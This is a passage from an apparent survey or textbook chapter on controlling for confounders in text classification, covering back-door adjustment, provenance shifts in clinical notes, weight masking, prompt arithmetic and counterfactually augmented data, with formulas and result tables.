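The coefficients change because the regression penalises large ones. It adds $\lambda \sum_k \theta_k^2$ to the training loss, where $\theta_k$ is the coefficient of feature $k$. If the hospital predicts the label, the regression can assign that effect to a single hospital feature or spread it over many words typical of the hospital. Landeiro and Culotta reduce the penalty for using the hospital feature by giving it the value $v$ instead of 1. To add 2 to the log-odds, a feature with $v = 1$ needs a coefficient of 2, which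 adds $4\lambda$ to the loss. With $v = 10$, it needs a coefficient of only 0.2, which adds $0.04\lambda$. A larger $v$ therefore shifts more of the effect onto the hospital feature, and the coefficients of the hospital's typical words shrink.

Landeiro and Culotta call this effect undertraining, and it is normally a problem. They cite an early self-driving system that relied on a prominent ditch beside the road during training and drove badly where there was no ditch. Here they want the model to rely on the confounder in the same way, because they can average the confounder out afterwards.

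Pearl uses the same formula for the effect of an intervention, but it does not have that meaning here, since rewriting the notes would leave the illness rate at 0.5. Landeiro and Culotta (2018) state in *Robust Text Classification under Confounding Shift* that their "goal is robust classification, not causal inference". The adjusted figure of 0.72 is not a causal effect. It also isn't the correct probability of illness given the symptom in a population where both hospitals have an illness rate of 0.5, which would be 0.8. The method is useful because its predictions depend less on which hospital a note came from.

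### Creating a confounding shift by subsampling

To test the method, Landeiro and Culotta needed data in which the relation between label and confounder changed by a known amount. Their main data set contained 6,000 Twitter users, split evenly between New York and Los Angeles and between men and women. The task was to predict a user's city from their tweets, with gender as the confounder. They inferred gender by comparing first names with US census lists.

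They chose which users to include and altered no labels. To make 90% of the men New Yorkers, for example, they could keep nine New York men for every Los Angeles man and nine Los Angeles women for every New York woman. Half of the users would still be men and half would live in New York. They varied this percentage from 10 to 90, separately for the training and test data, and averaged the results over five random samples for each combination.

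The unadjusted classifier's accuracy fell from 85% to 60% as the training and test data diverged. In one setting, adjustment raised accuracy from 60% to 81%. These gains required the larger value $v = 10$. Under large shifts, adjustment with $v = 10$ was about 15 percentage points more accurate than adjustment with $v = 1$ and about 20 points more accurate than no adjustment. With no shift, it lost at most about 2 points.

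As expected, when 90% of the New Yorkers in the training data were men, adjustment moved the coefficients of words such as "bestie", "leggings" and "makeup" close to zero, but shrank those of "brooklyn" and "dodgers" only a little. Adjustment also reduced a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a word predicts one city in the data as a whole but the other city among men and among women separately. As the association between city and gender grew stronger, the share of such words rose quickly for the unadjusted classifier but stayed roughly constant for the adjusted classifier with $v = 10$.

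A much simpler method, discarding users until all four combinations of city and gender were equally common, did equally well under large shifts. It did worse on a second data set of 50,000 film reviews labelled by sentiment, with the horror genre as the confounder. About 18% of the films were horror films, and 5% of the positive reviews were of horror films, so balancing discarded most of the data, and accuracy was about ten points lower than with the other methods. The main advantage of adjustment over balancing is therefore that it keeps all the data. Across both data sets, adjustment with $v = 10$ beat the unadjusted classifier at 19 sizes of shift, lost at 8 and did not differ significantly at 5. It lost where the training and test data were similar.

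Because a practitioner won't know how large the next shift will be, Landeiro and Culotta (2018) suggest choosing $v$ by simulating many shifts inside the training data. They score each candidate by its average F1 over the simulated shifts minus the standard deviation of F1, which can be weighted by how much stability matters.

### Shifts that happened without subsampling

Landeiro and Culotta also looked for naturally occurring shifts. One task was to predict whether members of the Canadian Parliament were Liberals or Conservatives from their speeches. The confounder was whether the speaker's party was in government, because government and opposition speakers talk differently. The Liberals governed during the 36th Parliament and the Conservatives during the 39th. A classifier trained on speeches from the 36th could therefore learn to label the language of government as Liberal.

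The researchers first trained on the 36th Parliament alone, then added speakers from the 39th one at a time. At first, every Liberal in the training data was in government, so the classifier had no way to separate the party's words from the government's. With only five speakers from the later Parliament, the balanced subsample was 5 to 15 points more accurate than the other methods. By 58 speakers, adjustment had overtaken the balanced subsample, and it finished 1 point ahead. The unadjusted classifier eventually caught up with the balanced subsample too. With the parties' roles completely reversed, adjustment helped only after some new data had been added, and its advantage over the unadjusted classifier faded as more was added.

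The second task used 977,000 tweets by members of the US Congress. The label was the member's party, and the confounder was whether the tweet was about health care. The researchers trained on four-week periods from late 2013 and tested on later periods up to August 2016, with different members in training and testing. The change in the correlation between topic and party ranged from −0.1 to 0.4, whereas it reached 1.6 in the artificial Twitter experiments. The unadjusted classifier's F1 score still fell from 78.5 with no shift to 64 at the largest shift, where the classifier adjusted with $v = 10$ scored about 8 points higher. This is probably the best evidence that moderate, gradual shifts are worth adjusting for.

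### Noisy, missing and harmless confounders

Adjustment assumes that the recorded confounder is correct, but researchers often have to predict it, for example by inferring gender from a name or from the tweets themselves. Landeiro and Culotta (2017), in *Controlling for Unobserved Confounds in Classification Using Correlational Constraints*, tested the effect of errors by randomly flipping some users' recorded gender. With correct records, adjustment raised F1 from 79 to 85 on test data in which the association with gender was weak, but the gain shrank quickly as errors increased. The standard deviation of F1 across shifts was 0.028 with no errors and 0.062 with 20% of the records wrong.

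Errors in measuring the confounder make it look less important than it is. Suppose gender is evenly split and its true correlation with city is 0.8. If 20% of the gender records are wrong at random, the correlation in the data is 0.48. The regression then gives the gender features too little weight, and words that indicate gender keep some of their influence.

Landeiro and Culotta offer two remedies, both of which need a separate set of users whose gender is known, to train a gender classifier and measure its errors. The first drops users whose predicted gender is uncertain. This discards a lot of data: a confidence threshold of 0.9 left about half of the users. The second remedy, correlation matching, estimates the true correlation $r$ from the observed one, $r'$:

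$$r = r' \sqrt{1 + \frac{V_e}{V_z}}$$

Here $V_e$ is the variance of the gender classifier's errors and $V_z$ is the variance of gender, which the method estimates by subtracting $V_e$ from the variance of the predictions. In the example, $V_e$ is 0.16 and the variance of the predictions is 0.25, so $V_z$ is 0.09 and the formula recovers 0.8. The method then changes predicted genders one by one, as long as each change brings the correlation closer to the estimate, and applies back-door adjustment to the corrected data.

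With a gender classifier whose F1 was 78, correlation matching improved city prediction by 10 to 15 points under the largest shifts, about as much as adjusting with users' true genders. When the gender classifier's F1 was below about 65, correlation matching did worse than using the classifier's predictions uncorrected. On a harder task, predicting whether a user smokes, correlation matching and adjustment with the true genders each lowered performance by about 5 points when there was no shift.

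Adjusting for a variable that isn't a confounder can also do harm. In the 2018 paper, Landeiro and Culotta predicted the sentiment of Yelp reviews while adjusting for both business type and the reviewer's gender. Adjustment improved F1 by up to 20% when sentiment's association with business type shifted, but it was slightly worse than no adjustment when the association with gender shifted. Men and women wrote similar reviews, and a classifier trained to tell them apart scored only 64. An unadjusted classifier could learn little about gender from the text, so the gender features only gave the model unhelpful inputs to fit. Landeiro and Culotta suggest adjusting only for variables that clearly affect the text, or setting $v$ for each variable according to how well the text predicts it.

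### Clinical notes from two hospitals

Ding and colleagues, who call the problem "confounding by provenance", applied the method to the Washington and MIMIC notes. Their training sets of 2,000 passages had drug abuse rates of 50% for Washington and 20% for MIMIC, close to the original rates. They built test sets with 1,287 combinations of shift and hospital mix. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision over all levels of recall. AUPRC is 1 for a perfect ranking and about equal to the share of positive cases for a random one.

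With word lists as input, the adjusted classifier scored between 0.90 and 0.94 and the unadjusted one between 0.87 and 0.95. Adjustment was better by 0.02 to 0.04 when positive cases became more common at MIMIC relative to Washington. When they became even more concentrated at Washington, the unadjusted classifier was better by 0.01 to 0.02. Ding and colleagues treat this asymmetry as an open question about where the method applies, but its direction is to be expected, because signs that a note came from Washington predicted drug abuse in training and predicted it even better when positive cases became more concentrated there. Adjustment protects against the association weakening or reversing, so it is a poor choice when the association is expected to strengthen.

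The researchers also replaced the word lists with vectors from Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT trained to give similar sentences similar vectors. Adjustment still helped, but performance fell more steeply under large shifts than it had with word lists. Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to Llama 2 in *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*. They measured robustness by the slope of AUPRC against the logarithm of the ratio between the two sources' positive rates, so a slope of zero means that the shift doesn't affect performance.

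In one setting with Sentence-BERT, adjustment reduced the slope from 0.035 to 0.005. The gains with Llama 2 were small. Before adjustment, Llama 2's vectors were more robust than Sentence-BERT's. In one comparison, the slope was 0.013 for Llama 2, 0.028 for Sentence-BERT and 0.016 for plain word lists. The larger model gave better predictions but was not much more robust than the word lists.

One likely reason adjustment works less well on such vectors is that they mix style and content. In a word list, "proforma" has its own coefficient, which can shrink to zero without affecting anything else, but in a vector of 384 numbers, every number may reflect both the hospital and the diagnosis. Ding and colleagues similarly suspect that logistic regression is too simple a classifier for these vectors.

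### Adjustment over review domains

In cross-domain sentiment analysis, a classifier trained on some kinds of review is applied to a kind that was not in its training data. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Domain Generalization via Causal Adjustment for Cross-Domain Sentiment Analysis*, treated the domain as the confounder and adjusted for it while training BERT instead of at prediction time. Their example is the word "hot", which is positive when it describes a pizza or a best-selling book but negative when it describes a computer processor.

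Their model passes BERT's vector for a review through two small networks. One is meant to extract features $m$ that mean the same in every domain, and the other features specific to the domain. The training loss rewards the second network for identifying the domain and rewards the two together for predicting the sentiment. A further term applies to $m$ alone. If $m$ is independent of the domain $d$, then $p(d \mid m) = p(d)$, and the adjusted and unadjusted predictions from $m$ are equal. The model therefore makes both predictions during training, and the loss includes the squared difference between their errors:

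$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adjustment}} = \big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{unadjusted}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{adjusted}}\big)^2$$

The researchers trained on three domains and tested on a fourth. On Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances, the model averaged 90.81% accuracy, compared with 89.53% for plain BERT and 89.60% for invariant risk minimisation. On a more varied set of airline, Amazon, film and Yelp reviews, it averaged 90.03%, compared with 88.16% for plain BERT. It was also more accurate than plain BERT on all 13 further product types they tried.

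These gains probably do not come from removing confounding. Each Amazon domain contained 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative reviews, so the domain did not predict sentiment. The domains differ in the meaning of words such as "hot", which is a different problem from a hospital's illness rate. The condition is also necessary but not sufficient, because the two errors can be equal even if $m$ still depends on the domain. Average accuracy on the Amazon domains was 89.1% when Wang and colleagues removed the terms for the invariant features and 89.7% when they removed those for the domain-specific features, so neither half alone really improved on plain BERT.

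They also compared their model with the version of ChatGPT available at the time. Given three examples, ChatGPT did better on books (93.86% to 90.20%) and worse on tools and hardware (91.84% to 93.88%).

### Removing a confounder from a neural model's weights

Logistic regression on fixed vectors has one obvious place to put the confounder, but a fine-tuned neural network can store information about it anywhere in millions of weights during training. Sheng, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Confounding in Speech-Based Dementia Detection through Weight Masking*, tried to find the weights holding that information and set them to zero. Their data were transcripts of people with and without dementia describing a picture or talking about their lives, and the confounder was the speaker's gender.

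Their first method, the Extended Confounding Filter, fine-tunes BERT to detect dementia and saves the result. It then continues training the model to predict gender and records how much each weight changes. The 15% of weights that change most in each matrix are presumably those most involved with gender, so the method sets them to zero in the saved dementia model. The researchers repeated this while allowing more and more layers to change, starting at the output. Dementia detection still worked well when they removed weights from the upper layers, but removing even a small fraction of the weights in the lowest layer, which turns tokens into vectors, changed performance drastically.

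The second method, the Dual Filter, trains two copies of BERT from the same starting point, one on dementia and one on gender. It compares the weights that changed most in each copy, and can then delete those that changed a lot in both, those that changed a lot only in the gender copy, or both groups.

Sheng and colleagues kept dementia and gender evenly split in all their samples but varied the share of cases that came from each gender. In one setting, 83% of men and 17% of women in the training data had dementia, and the test data reversed these rates. Before masking, AUPRC was 0.83, and the false positive rates for men and women differed by 0.23. Masking 10% of the weights (setting them to zero), chosen from those that changed a lot in both copies, reduced the difference to 0.03 and AUPRC to 0.80.

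That is a good trade-off if it holds up, but the datasets are small. One collection has 290 participants, and each experiment drew 750 training, validation and test examples, so many were duplicates. No version of the method was consistently best. At a milder shift, the Extended Confounding Filter gave the best balance on one collection, while deleting the gender-specific weights worked best on the other. It is also unclear whether gender should count as spurious, since sex is a risk factor for Alzheimer's disease. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a speech-based test should detect cognitive decline rather than a speaker's gender.

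### Subtracting a confounder with prompts

Changing a large model's weights takes a lot of compute, so Sheng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Interact*, keep the weights fixed and train a soft prompt, a short sequence of vectors placed before the text's own token vectors. Training adjusts these vectors, which need not correspond to any words, until the model performs the task. The method builds on task arithmetic, in which researchers treat the change that training produces as a vector, adding it to give a model a skill or subtracting it to remove one.

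The basic version of prompt arithmetic trains one soft prompt to predict the label and another to predict the confounder, both starting from $P_0$. It then subtracts some of the confounder prompt's change from the label prompt's change. The effects of two changes to a neural network don't simply add up, but they do in a linear approximation of the network. A second version therefore trains both prompts on such an approximation, which separates the two tasks better but makes the model worse at each.

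Sheng and colleagues combine the two in a method they call Hybrid Prompt Arithmetic (HyPA). They first train the label prompt on the real network, which gives a change $\tau_t$. They then approximate the network linearly around that trained prompt and learn the confounder's direction $\tau_c$ there. The final prompt is

$$P = P_0 + \tau_t + \lambda\,\tau_c$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much of the confounder's direction to remove. They choose $\lambda$ by performance on the worst-served group in validation data with the same distribution as the training data, so the choice requires no knowledge of the coming shift.

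The main experiments used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with a soft prompt of 100 vectors. Positive cases were five times as common in one group as in the other in the training data, and the ratio was reversed in the test data. The table gives the average AUPRC over five runs, first with the positives concentrated in one group and then in the other. SHAC is the two-site collection of social-history passages.

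| Data | Plain | Linear | HyPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAC | 0.864 / 0.581 | 0.610 / 0.667 | 0.919 / 0.654 |
| MIMIC | 0.413 / 0.451 | 0.511 / 0.518 | 0.443 / 0.509 |
| Hate speech | 0.453 / 0.497 | 0.454 / 0.560 | 0.656 / 0.532 |
| Civil Comments | 0.534 / 0.706 | 0.536 / 0.566 | 0.788 / 0.751 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.951 / 0.957 | 0.854 / 0.869 | 0.967 / 0.978 |

HyPA has the highest score in six of the ten cases and the linear version in the other four. Since half of the test cases are positive, a random ranking would score about 0.5. So on the MIMIC task, no method learned anything that still helped after the reversal, and the linear version scored highest there only because it was close to random. The linear version's scores often vary least across shifts, but the scores of a classifier that has learned little would also vary little. Averaged over all the shifts tested, HyPA was best in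 nine of the ten cases, though sometimes by a small margin.

The results also vary widely between runs. For SHAC with the positives concentrated in the second group, HyPA's standard deviation over the five runs was 0.200, far larger than the differences between methods. The theory behind task arithmetic assumes that different tasks involve different inputs, but here both prompts learn from the same texts. HyPA seems to improve on plain prompt arithmetic, but it doesn't reliably remove a confounder.

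### Confounders nobody recorded

Like the invariance penalties, all of these methods need someone to have named the confounder and labelled at least some texts with it. Landeiro and Culotta use a simple linear model to show what happens otherwise. Suppose that the label depends on a text feature $x$ and a confounder $z$, and that $z$ is itself related to $x$:

$$y = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \beta_2 z + \varepsilon, \qquad z = \delta_0 + \delta_1 x + \tau$$

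A regression that leaves out $z$ gives $x$ the coefficient $\beta_1 + \beta_2\delta_1$ instead of $\beta_1$. The extra term, $\beta_2\delta_1$, is the omitted variable bias. In the two-hospital example, "proforma" has no effect of its own, so $\beta_1 = 0$. The hospitals' illness rates differ by 0.6. The probability that a note came from the first hospital is 0.9 if it contains the word and 0.1 if it doesn't, a difference of 0.8. The bias is therefore $\beta_2\delta_1 = 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$, which equals the difference between the illness rates among notes with the word (0.74) and without it (0.26).

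The bias is zero if the text contains no information about the confounder, which is why gender did so little harm in the Yelp reviews. For the same reason, the text can't replace a missing record of such a variable. If a doctor never wrote down how severe an illness was, and nothing else in the note reflects it, then neither the note nor a model's hidden states computed from it can be used to adjust for severity. This matters little for a classifier that sees only the note, but more for someone who hopes to use the notes to adjust for how ill patients were when estimating whether a treatment worked.

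The product also limits how much bias an omitted confounder can cause. Suppose the notes don't record whether a doctor wrote them by day or by night. An analyst might argue that, within a hospital, illness rates differ by at most 0.1 between day and night, and that the probability of a note being written at night differs by at most 0.5 between notes with and without a given word. Leaving out the time of day could then account for a difference of at most 0.05 in the illness rate between notes with and without the word. If the observed difference were 0.2, most of it would have to come from something else. Both limits must come from outside knowledge, because the data don't include the time. The calculation also assumes linear relations and a single omitted variable, so it is only a rough guide for a neural classifier.

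## Counterfactual edits written by people

Rewriting the text can control for a confounder even if nobody has identified it. Suppose a person turns a negative film review into a positive one while changing as little as possible. The genre, actors' names and length stay roughly the same, as do any features that nobody thought to record. When a classifier is trained on both versions, these features appear equally often with each label, so they don't help predict it.

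Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) turned this idea into a method in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*. They call a training set with both the original and edited texts counterfactually augmented data. The editor changes the label and tries to keep everything else, whereas the counterfactual note in the hospital example kept the diagnosis and changed the hospital.

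### How the editors worked

Kaushik and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to revise 2,500 film reviews from IMDb, half positive and half negative. The workers had to change each review so that the opposite label fit, keep it coherent and make no unnecessary changes. Two workers revised each review. The researchers read every revision, rejected about 2% and chose one acceptable version of each review at random. This left 1,707 pairs of reviews for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

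One worker changed a film's "worst ever" scene to its "wildest ever" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Others put words of praise in quotation marks to make them sarcastic, or changed "is fantastic" to "is supposed to be fantastic". Two workers given the same review mostly changed different places. Of the positions that either worker changed, both changed 25.5%, and only 16.2% in the longest reviews.

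The second data set came from SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. Each pair has a premise, a hypothesis and a label for whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Workers rewrote the hypothesis twice, once to fit each of the other two labels. For a premise about students in a lecture hall, a worker changed "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field", which turned entailment into contradiction. In a separate task, workers rewrote the premise twice and left the hypothesis unchanged. Three other workers checked each new pair. The training set has about 1,670 original pairs and 6,664 revised ones.

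In pilot studies, workers took about five minutes to revise a review and four to revise a sentence. Payments to workers for the whole study totaled $10,778.

### Accuracy on original and revised text

The table shows the percentage accuracy of two classifiers on the film reviews. One is a linear support vector machine, whose only input is how often each word occurs in a review. The other is BERT, fine-tuned on the reviews.

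| Training data | Linear, original | Linear, revised | BERT, original | BERT, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both (3,400) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 original and 1,700 revised | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

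The linear classifier trained on original reviews did about as well as chance on the revised ones. A revised review keeps most of the original's words, so a word like "horror" points to the wrong label, and such words probably offset the ones the editor had changed. BERT's accuracy fell by only about 5 points. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that the much larger body of text BERT was pretrained on contained fewer of these patterns.

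Training on the combined data instead of the same number of original reviews lowered each classifier's score on original reviews by less than 2 points and raised the linear classifier's score on revised reviews by 33 points. The linear classifier also stopped giving large weights to words such as "romantic" and "horror". But a classifier trained on revised reviews may simply have learned the editors' habits. When the researchers trained BERT to tell revised reviews from original ones, it was right 77.3% of the time, so the edits leave detectable traces.

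Unedited text is therefore a better test. BERT trained on the combined reviews was more accurate than BERT trained on 3,400 original reviews, by 5.1 points on Amazon reviews, 3.6 on tweets and 4.1 on Yelp reviews. A follow-up, *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020), repeated the comparison on test sets with equal numbers of positive and negative texts. BERT gained 3.3 points on Amazon reviews, 10.2 on tweets and 2.3 on Yelp reviews, and the linear classifier gained between 3.7 and 4.8 points. Adding reviews flipped by automatic systems of the time helped less and often lowered accuracy.

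The inference results were more mixed. BERT trained on 8,300 pairs, a mix of original and revised, scored 73.5% on original SNLI pairs and 64.6% on pairs with revised premises. BERT trained on 8,300 original pairs scored 77.8% and 44.6% on the same two tests. When trained on 500,000 original pairs, it scored 90.4% and 54.3%, and it did better than the model trained on the mix on pairs with revised hypotheses (74.3% to 69.6%).

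The augmented data weakened one known shortcut. SNLI hypotheses often reveal the label, so a model can do well without the premise. A small network given only the hypotheses scored 60.2% after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs and 44.0% after training on the same number of augmented ones. Always choosing the most common label would score 34.7%. Accuracy dropped because rewriting the premise pairs the same hypothesis with three different labels.

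### "Romance" and "predictable"

Counting words shows why the method works and how it can do harm. Suppose ten reviews contain the word "romance", and eight of them are positive. A classifier that used only this word would give such a review an 80% chance of being positive. Editors then revise all ten reviews to reverse their sentiment. They have no reason to change "romance", so the word also appears in eight new negative reviews and two new positive ones. Across all twenty reviews, it appears in ten positive and ten negative ones, so it no longer helps predict the label.

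Suppose ten reviews contain "predictable", eight of them negative. An editor might change "The plot is predictable and the acting is wooden" to "The plot is predictable but the acting is superb". The review is now positive, so the editor has no need to change "predictable" as well. If editors flip all ten reviews in this way, the original and edited reviews together contain "predictable" ten times with each label. The word is still a criticism, though, and a classifier that has learned to ignore it has no evidence that a review is negative when the only complaint is that the plot is predictable. In Eisenstein's terms, the word is no longer informative, even though the label is not invariant to it.

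How well a useful word still predicts the label depends on how often editors change it. If they delete "predictable" from four of the eight negative reviews as they flip them, the word ends up in ten negative reviews and six positive ones, so 62.5% of the reviews containing it are negative. Editors can also strengthen the association by adding the word, as when one of Kaushik and colleagues' workers made a review negative by inserting "predictable" before "landscape". The rule against unnecessary changes ensures that "romance" appears equally often with both labels, but it also discourages editors from changing every word that matters.

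### Comparisons with the same amount of ordinary data

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether training on the SNLI edits helps models generalize better than training on unedited pairs. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a successor to BERT trained on more text, on three training sets: the 8,300 augmented pairs, 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and the 1,700 original pairs that people had edited. They tested the models on MNLI, which uses the same task with sentences from ten other sources.

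Augmented data was better than the 1,700 original pairs alone but no better than the same amount of ordinary data. One likely reason is that edited sentences repeat most of their originals. The augmented set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set. Huang and colleagues cite work by Bowman and others that found that editing an example takes about as long as writing a new one. If so, the money would be at least as well spent on new examples.

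They also ran tests for particular weaknesses. Results were similar in most categories, but models trained on the augmented data did worse on negation. The negation test adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis, which leaves its meaning unchanged but introduces the word "not". These models did worse on this test than models trained on only the 1,700 original pairs in the augmented data, so adding the edits made the models less robust.

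Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found a probable cause in the edits, which had strengthened SNLI's existing association between negation words and contradiction. Inserting "not" is an easy way to create a contradiction. On pairs where the hypothesis contained a negation but did not contradict the premise, accuracy was 63.3% with ordinary training data and 55.7% with augmented data. The edits similarly strengthened another shortcut, the tendency of pairs that share most of their words to be labelled entailment.

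These findings are compatible with the gains on film reviews. Kaushik and colleagues tested their inference models only on SNLI and its revised versions, and the models trained on augmented data also did worse on the ordinary pairs. The difference between the tasks could also matter. A reviewer usually expresses an opinion in several places, so the editor has to make several changes. Changing one word is often enough to reverse the relation between two short sentences.

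### When editors change only some of the evidence

Joshi and He attribute the method's failures to the narrow range of edits, and they use a simple model to show how this could happen. The label $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. A text has robust features $x_r$, whose relation to the label is the same everywhere, and spurious features $x_s$, whose relation to it can change:

$$x_r \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_r, I), \qquad x_s \mid y \sim \mathcal{N}(y\mu_s, I)$$

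A linear regression trained on such data uses both kinds of feature. A complete edit moves the robust features to the centre of the opposite class, by adding $-2y\mu_r$, and leaves the spurious ones unchanged. The spurious features are then unrelated to the label in the combined data, so the regression gives them a weight of zero. If the editors change only some of the robust features, the unchanged ones also become unrelated to the label and get a weight of zero, just as "predictable" did.

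Whether this is better or worse than no augmentation depends on how much the editors leave out. Let $\mu_r$ and $\mu_s$ both have length 1, and let $a$ be the squared length of the part of $\mu_r$ that belongs to the edited features, so that $a = 1$ means a complete edit. The error is the average squared difference from the predictions of the ideal regression, which uses all the robust features and no spurious ones. On test data where the spurious features are unrelated to the label, the errors work out as

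$$\text{ordinary data: } \frac{1}{6}, \qquad \text{augmented data: } \frac{1-a}{2(1+a)}$$

The two are equal at $a = 0.5$, so augmentation does harm if the edits cover less than half of the robust signal. Joshi and He give the threshold as about 0.77, which does not seem to follow from their stated assumptions. *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses a related formula, based on the angle between a classifier's weights and the ideal ones, that also gives 0.5 in this case. With either threshold, incomplete edits can be worse than none.

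To test this on real text, Joshi and He sorted the SNLI edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 700 original pairs and their 700 edited versions, and the comparison set had 1,400 ordinary pairs. The table shows percentage accuracy on each type of edit, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Quantity changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
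|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on single-word replacements helped with that type of edit but did worse than training on ordinary data for every other type. Training on insertions lowered accuracy on changes of negation by 14 points. Training on phrase replacements, a broad category that overlaps with the others, did less harm. Accuracy on MNLI rose as the researchers included more types of edit while keeping the total at 1,400 examples.

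A second experiment supports the explanation less clearly. It used BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, with 683 of the 9,427 training examples replaced by edits of one type. Training on most types of edit also raised accuracy on other types. For example, training on single-word replacements raised accuracy on changes of quantity from 61.0% to 70.8%. Only training on changes of negation lowered accuracy on other types, by 2 to 3 points on two of them. Learning one kind of edit can therefore keep a model from using other evidence, but it doesn't always.

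The benefit also depended on the amount of data and on the model. On MNLI, augmented SNLI data beat ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples. Joshi and He think that more ordinary examples keep adding new kinds of evidence, while editors tend to repeat the same kinds of change. Using the full augmented set instead of ordinary data raised BERT's MNLI score from 59.7% to 60.2% but lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%. A model pretrained on more text may already recognise most of what the edits could teach it.

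That comparison suggests these training results may not apply directly to current language models. BERT, RoBERTa and the other models in these experiments date from 2020 or earlier and are small by today's standards. If the advantage disappears when RoBERTa replaces BERT, the gains on film reviews could also be smaller for a stronger model.

### Adding noise to edited and unedited words

In their follow-up paper, Kaushik and colleagues defend the method by testing whether editors change the right words. They start with a simple causal model in which a hidden variable influences two features, but only the first affects the label. In a review, the first feature might be the opinions and the second the genre. A regression gives the second feature no weight if the first is measured exactly, but if the first is measured with error, the second becomes useful as an indirect clue to the first.

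When all the effects and background variances are set to 1, and the measurement error has variance $s$, the regression weights are

$$\beta_1 = \frac{3}{3 + 2s}, \qquad \beta_2 = \frac{s}{3 + 2s}$$

With no error, the weights are 1 and 0. At $s = 3$ they are equal, and as the error grows they approach 0 and 0.5. Noise in the causal feature therefore makes the regression rely on the spurious one. Noise in the spurious feature has the opposite effect if the causal feature is also noisy. Kaushik and colleagues argue that something similar applies to text, because a model trained on limited data represents text imperfectly.

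They therefore predicted that, if editors change the causal words, replacing those words with random ones before training would make a classifier less accurate, especially on other kinds of text. Replacing the unedited words would make it more accurate on other kinds of text. They tested both predictions on the 1,700 original reviews. The table gives percentage accuracy after they replaced all the words of each kind. The linear classifier's starting accuracy is higher here than in the first paper, so the changes in accuracy are more informative than the accuracies themselves.

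| Words replaced in training | Linear, IMDb | Linear, Yelp | BERT, IMDb | BERT, Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 79.9 | 87.4 | 83.7 |
| Edited | 76.7 | 51.5 | 69.0 | 52.3 |
| Unedited | 78.0 | 81.4 | 71.3 | 70.1 |

Replacing the edited words with random words reduced both classifiers almost to guessing on Yelp. Replacing the unedited words, which make up most of a review, raised the linear classifier's accuracy on Yelp by 1.5 points, as predicted, but lowered BERT's by 13.6. Replacing only 10% of the unedited words raised BERT's accuracy by 1.7 points. The 13.6-point loss could mean that the unedited words contain real evidence about sentiment, or that BERT learns badly from text that is mostly random words.

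An experiment on inference gave a similar result with words that annotators had highlighted as important, rather than words that editors had changed. Replacing the highlighted words lowered BERT's accuracy on other data sets by 21.3 to 31.5 points. Replacing the rest lowered it by 2.3 to 5.5 points, so the predicted improvement again did not appear. The highlighted words outnumbered the others in many of these pairs, which may explain part of the difference. The researchers also tried choosing the important film-review words automatically, from a network's attention weights or from how strongly each word influenced its output. The results did not follow the predicted pattern, which suggests that people's judgements add something these methods do not.

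These experiments are good evidence that editors change words that matter, but they can't show that editors change all of them. The word "predictable" could be among those left unedited, and a linear classifier could still do better without the unedited words if more of them were misleading than useful. Joshi and He's explanation is compatible with the defence because the edits can be well chosen and still incomplete. The noise experiments also don't compare the cost of editing with the cost of new examples, as Huang and colleagues did. Kaushik and colleagues call their analysis speculative. They also point out that a spurious association may persist in new data. For example, an association between genre and sentiment in book reviews might also hold in audiobook reviews.

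### Training objectives meant to repair the method

If edited data leads a model to ignore useful words, one remedy is to change how the model learns from it. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capability of Language Models*, call the problem "myopia" and add two penalties to the ordinary training loss $\mathcal{L}_P$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_P + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{IRM} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{OCD}$$

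The first is the penalty from invariant risk minimisation, with the original data as one environment and the augmented data as the other. Fan and colleagues hope the original data will restore the useful features that the edits hid.

The second penalty applies to each pair of original and edited texts. A classifier's last layer compares the vector for the text with one vector for each label, and the closest match determines the prediction. The text's vector therefore has a part that lies along the label vectors and affects the prediction, and a remainder $h_\perp$ that does not. Since the edit should change only what matters for the label, the remainder should be the same for the original text and for the edited one, whose remainder is $h^*_\perp$:

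$$\mathcal{L}_{OCD} = \lVert h_\perp - h^*_\perp \rVert^2$$

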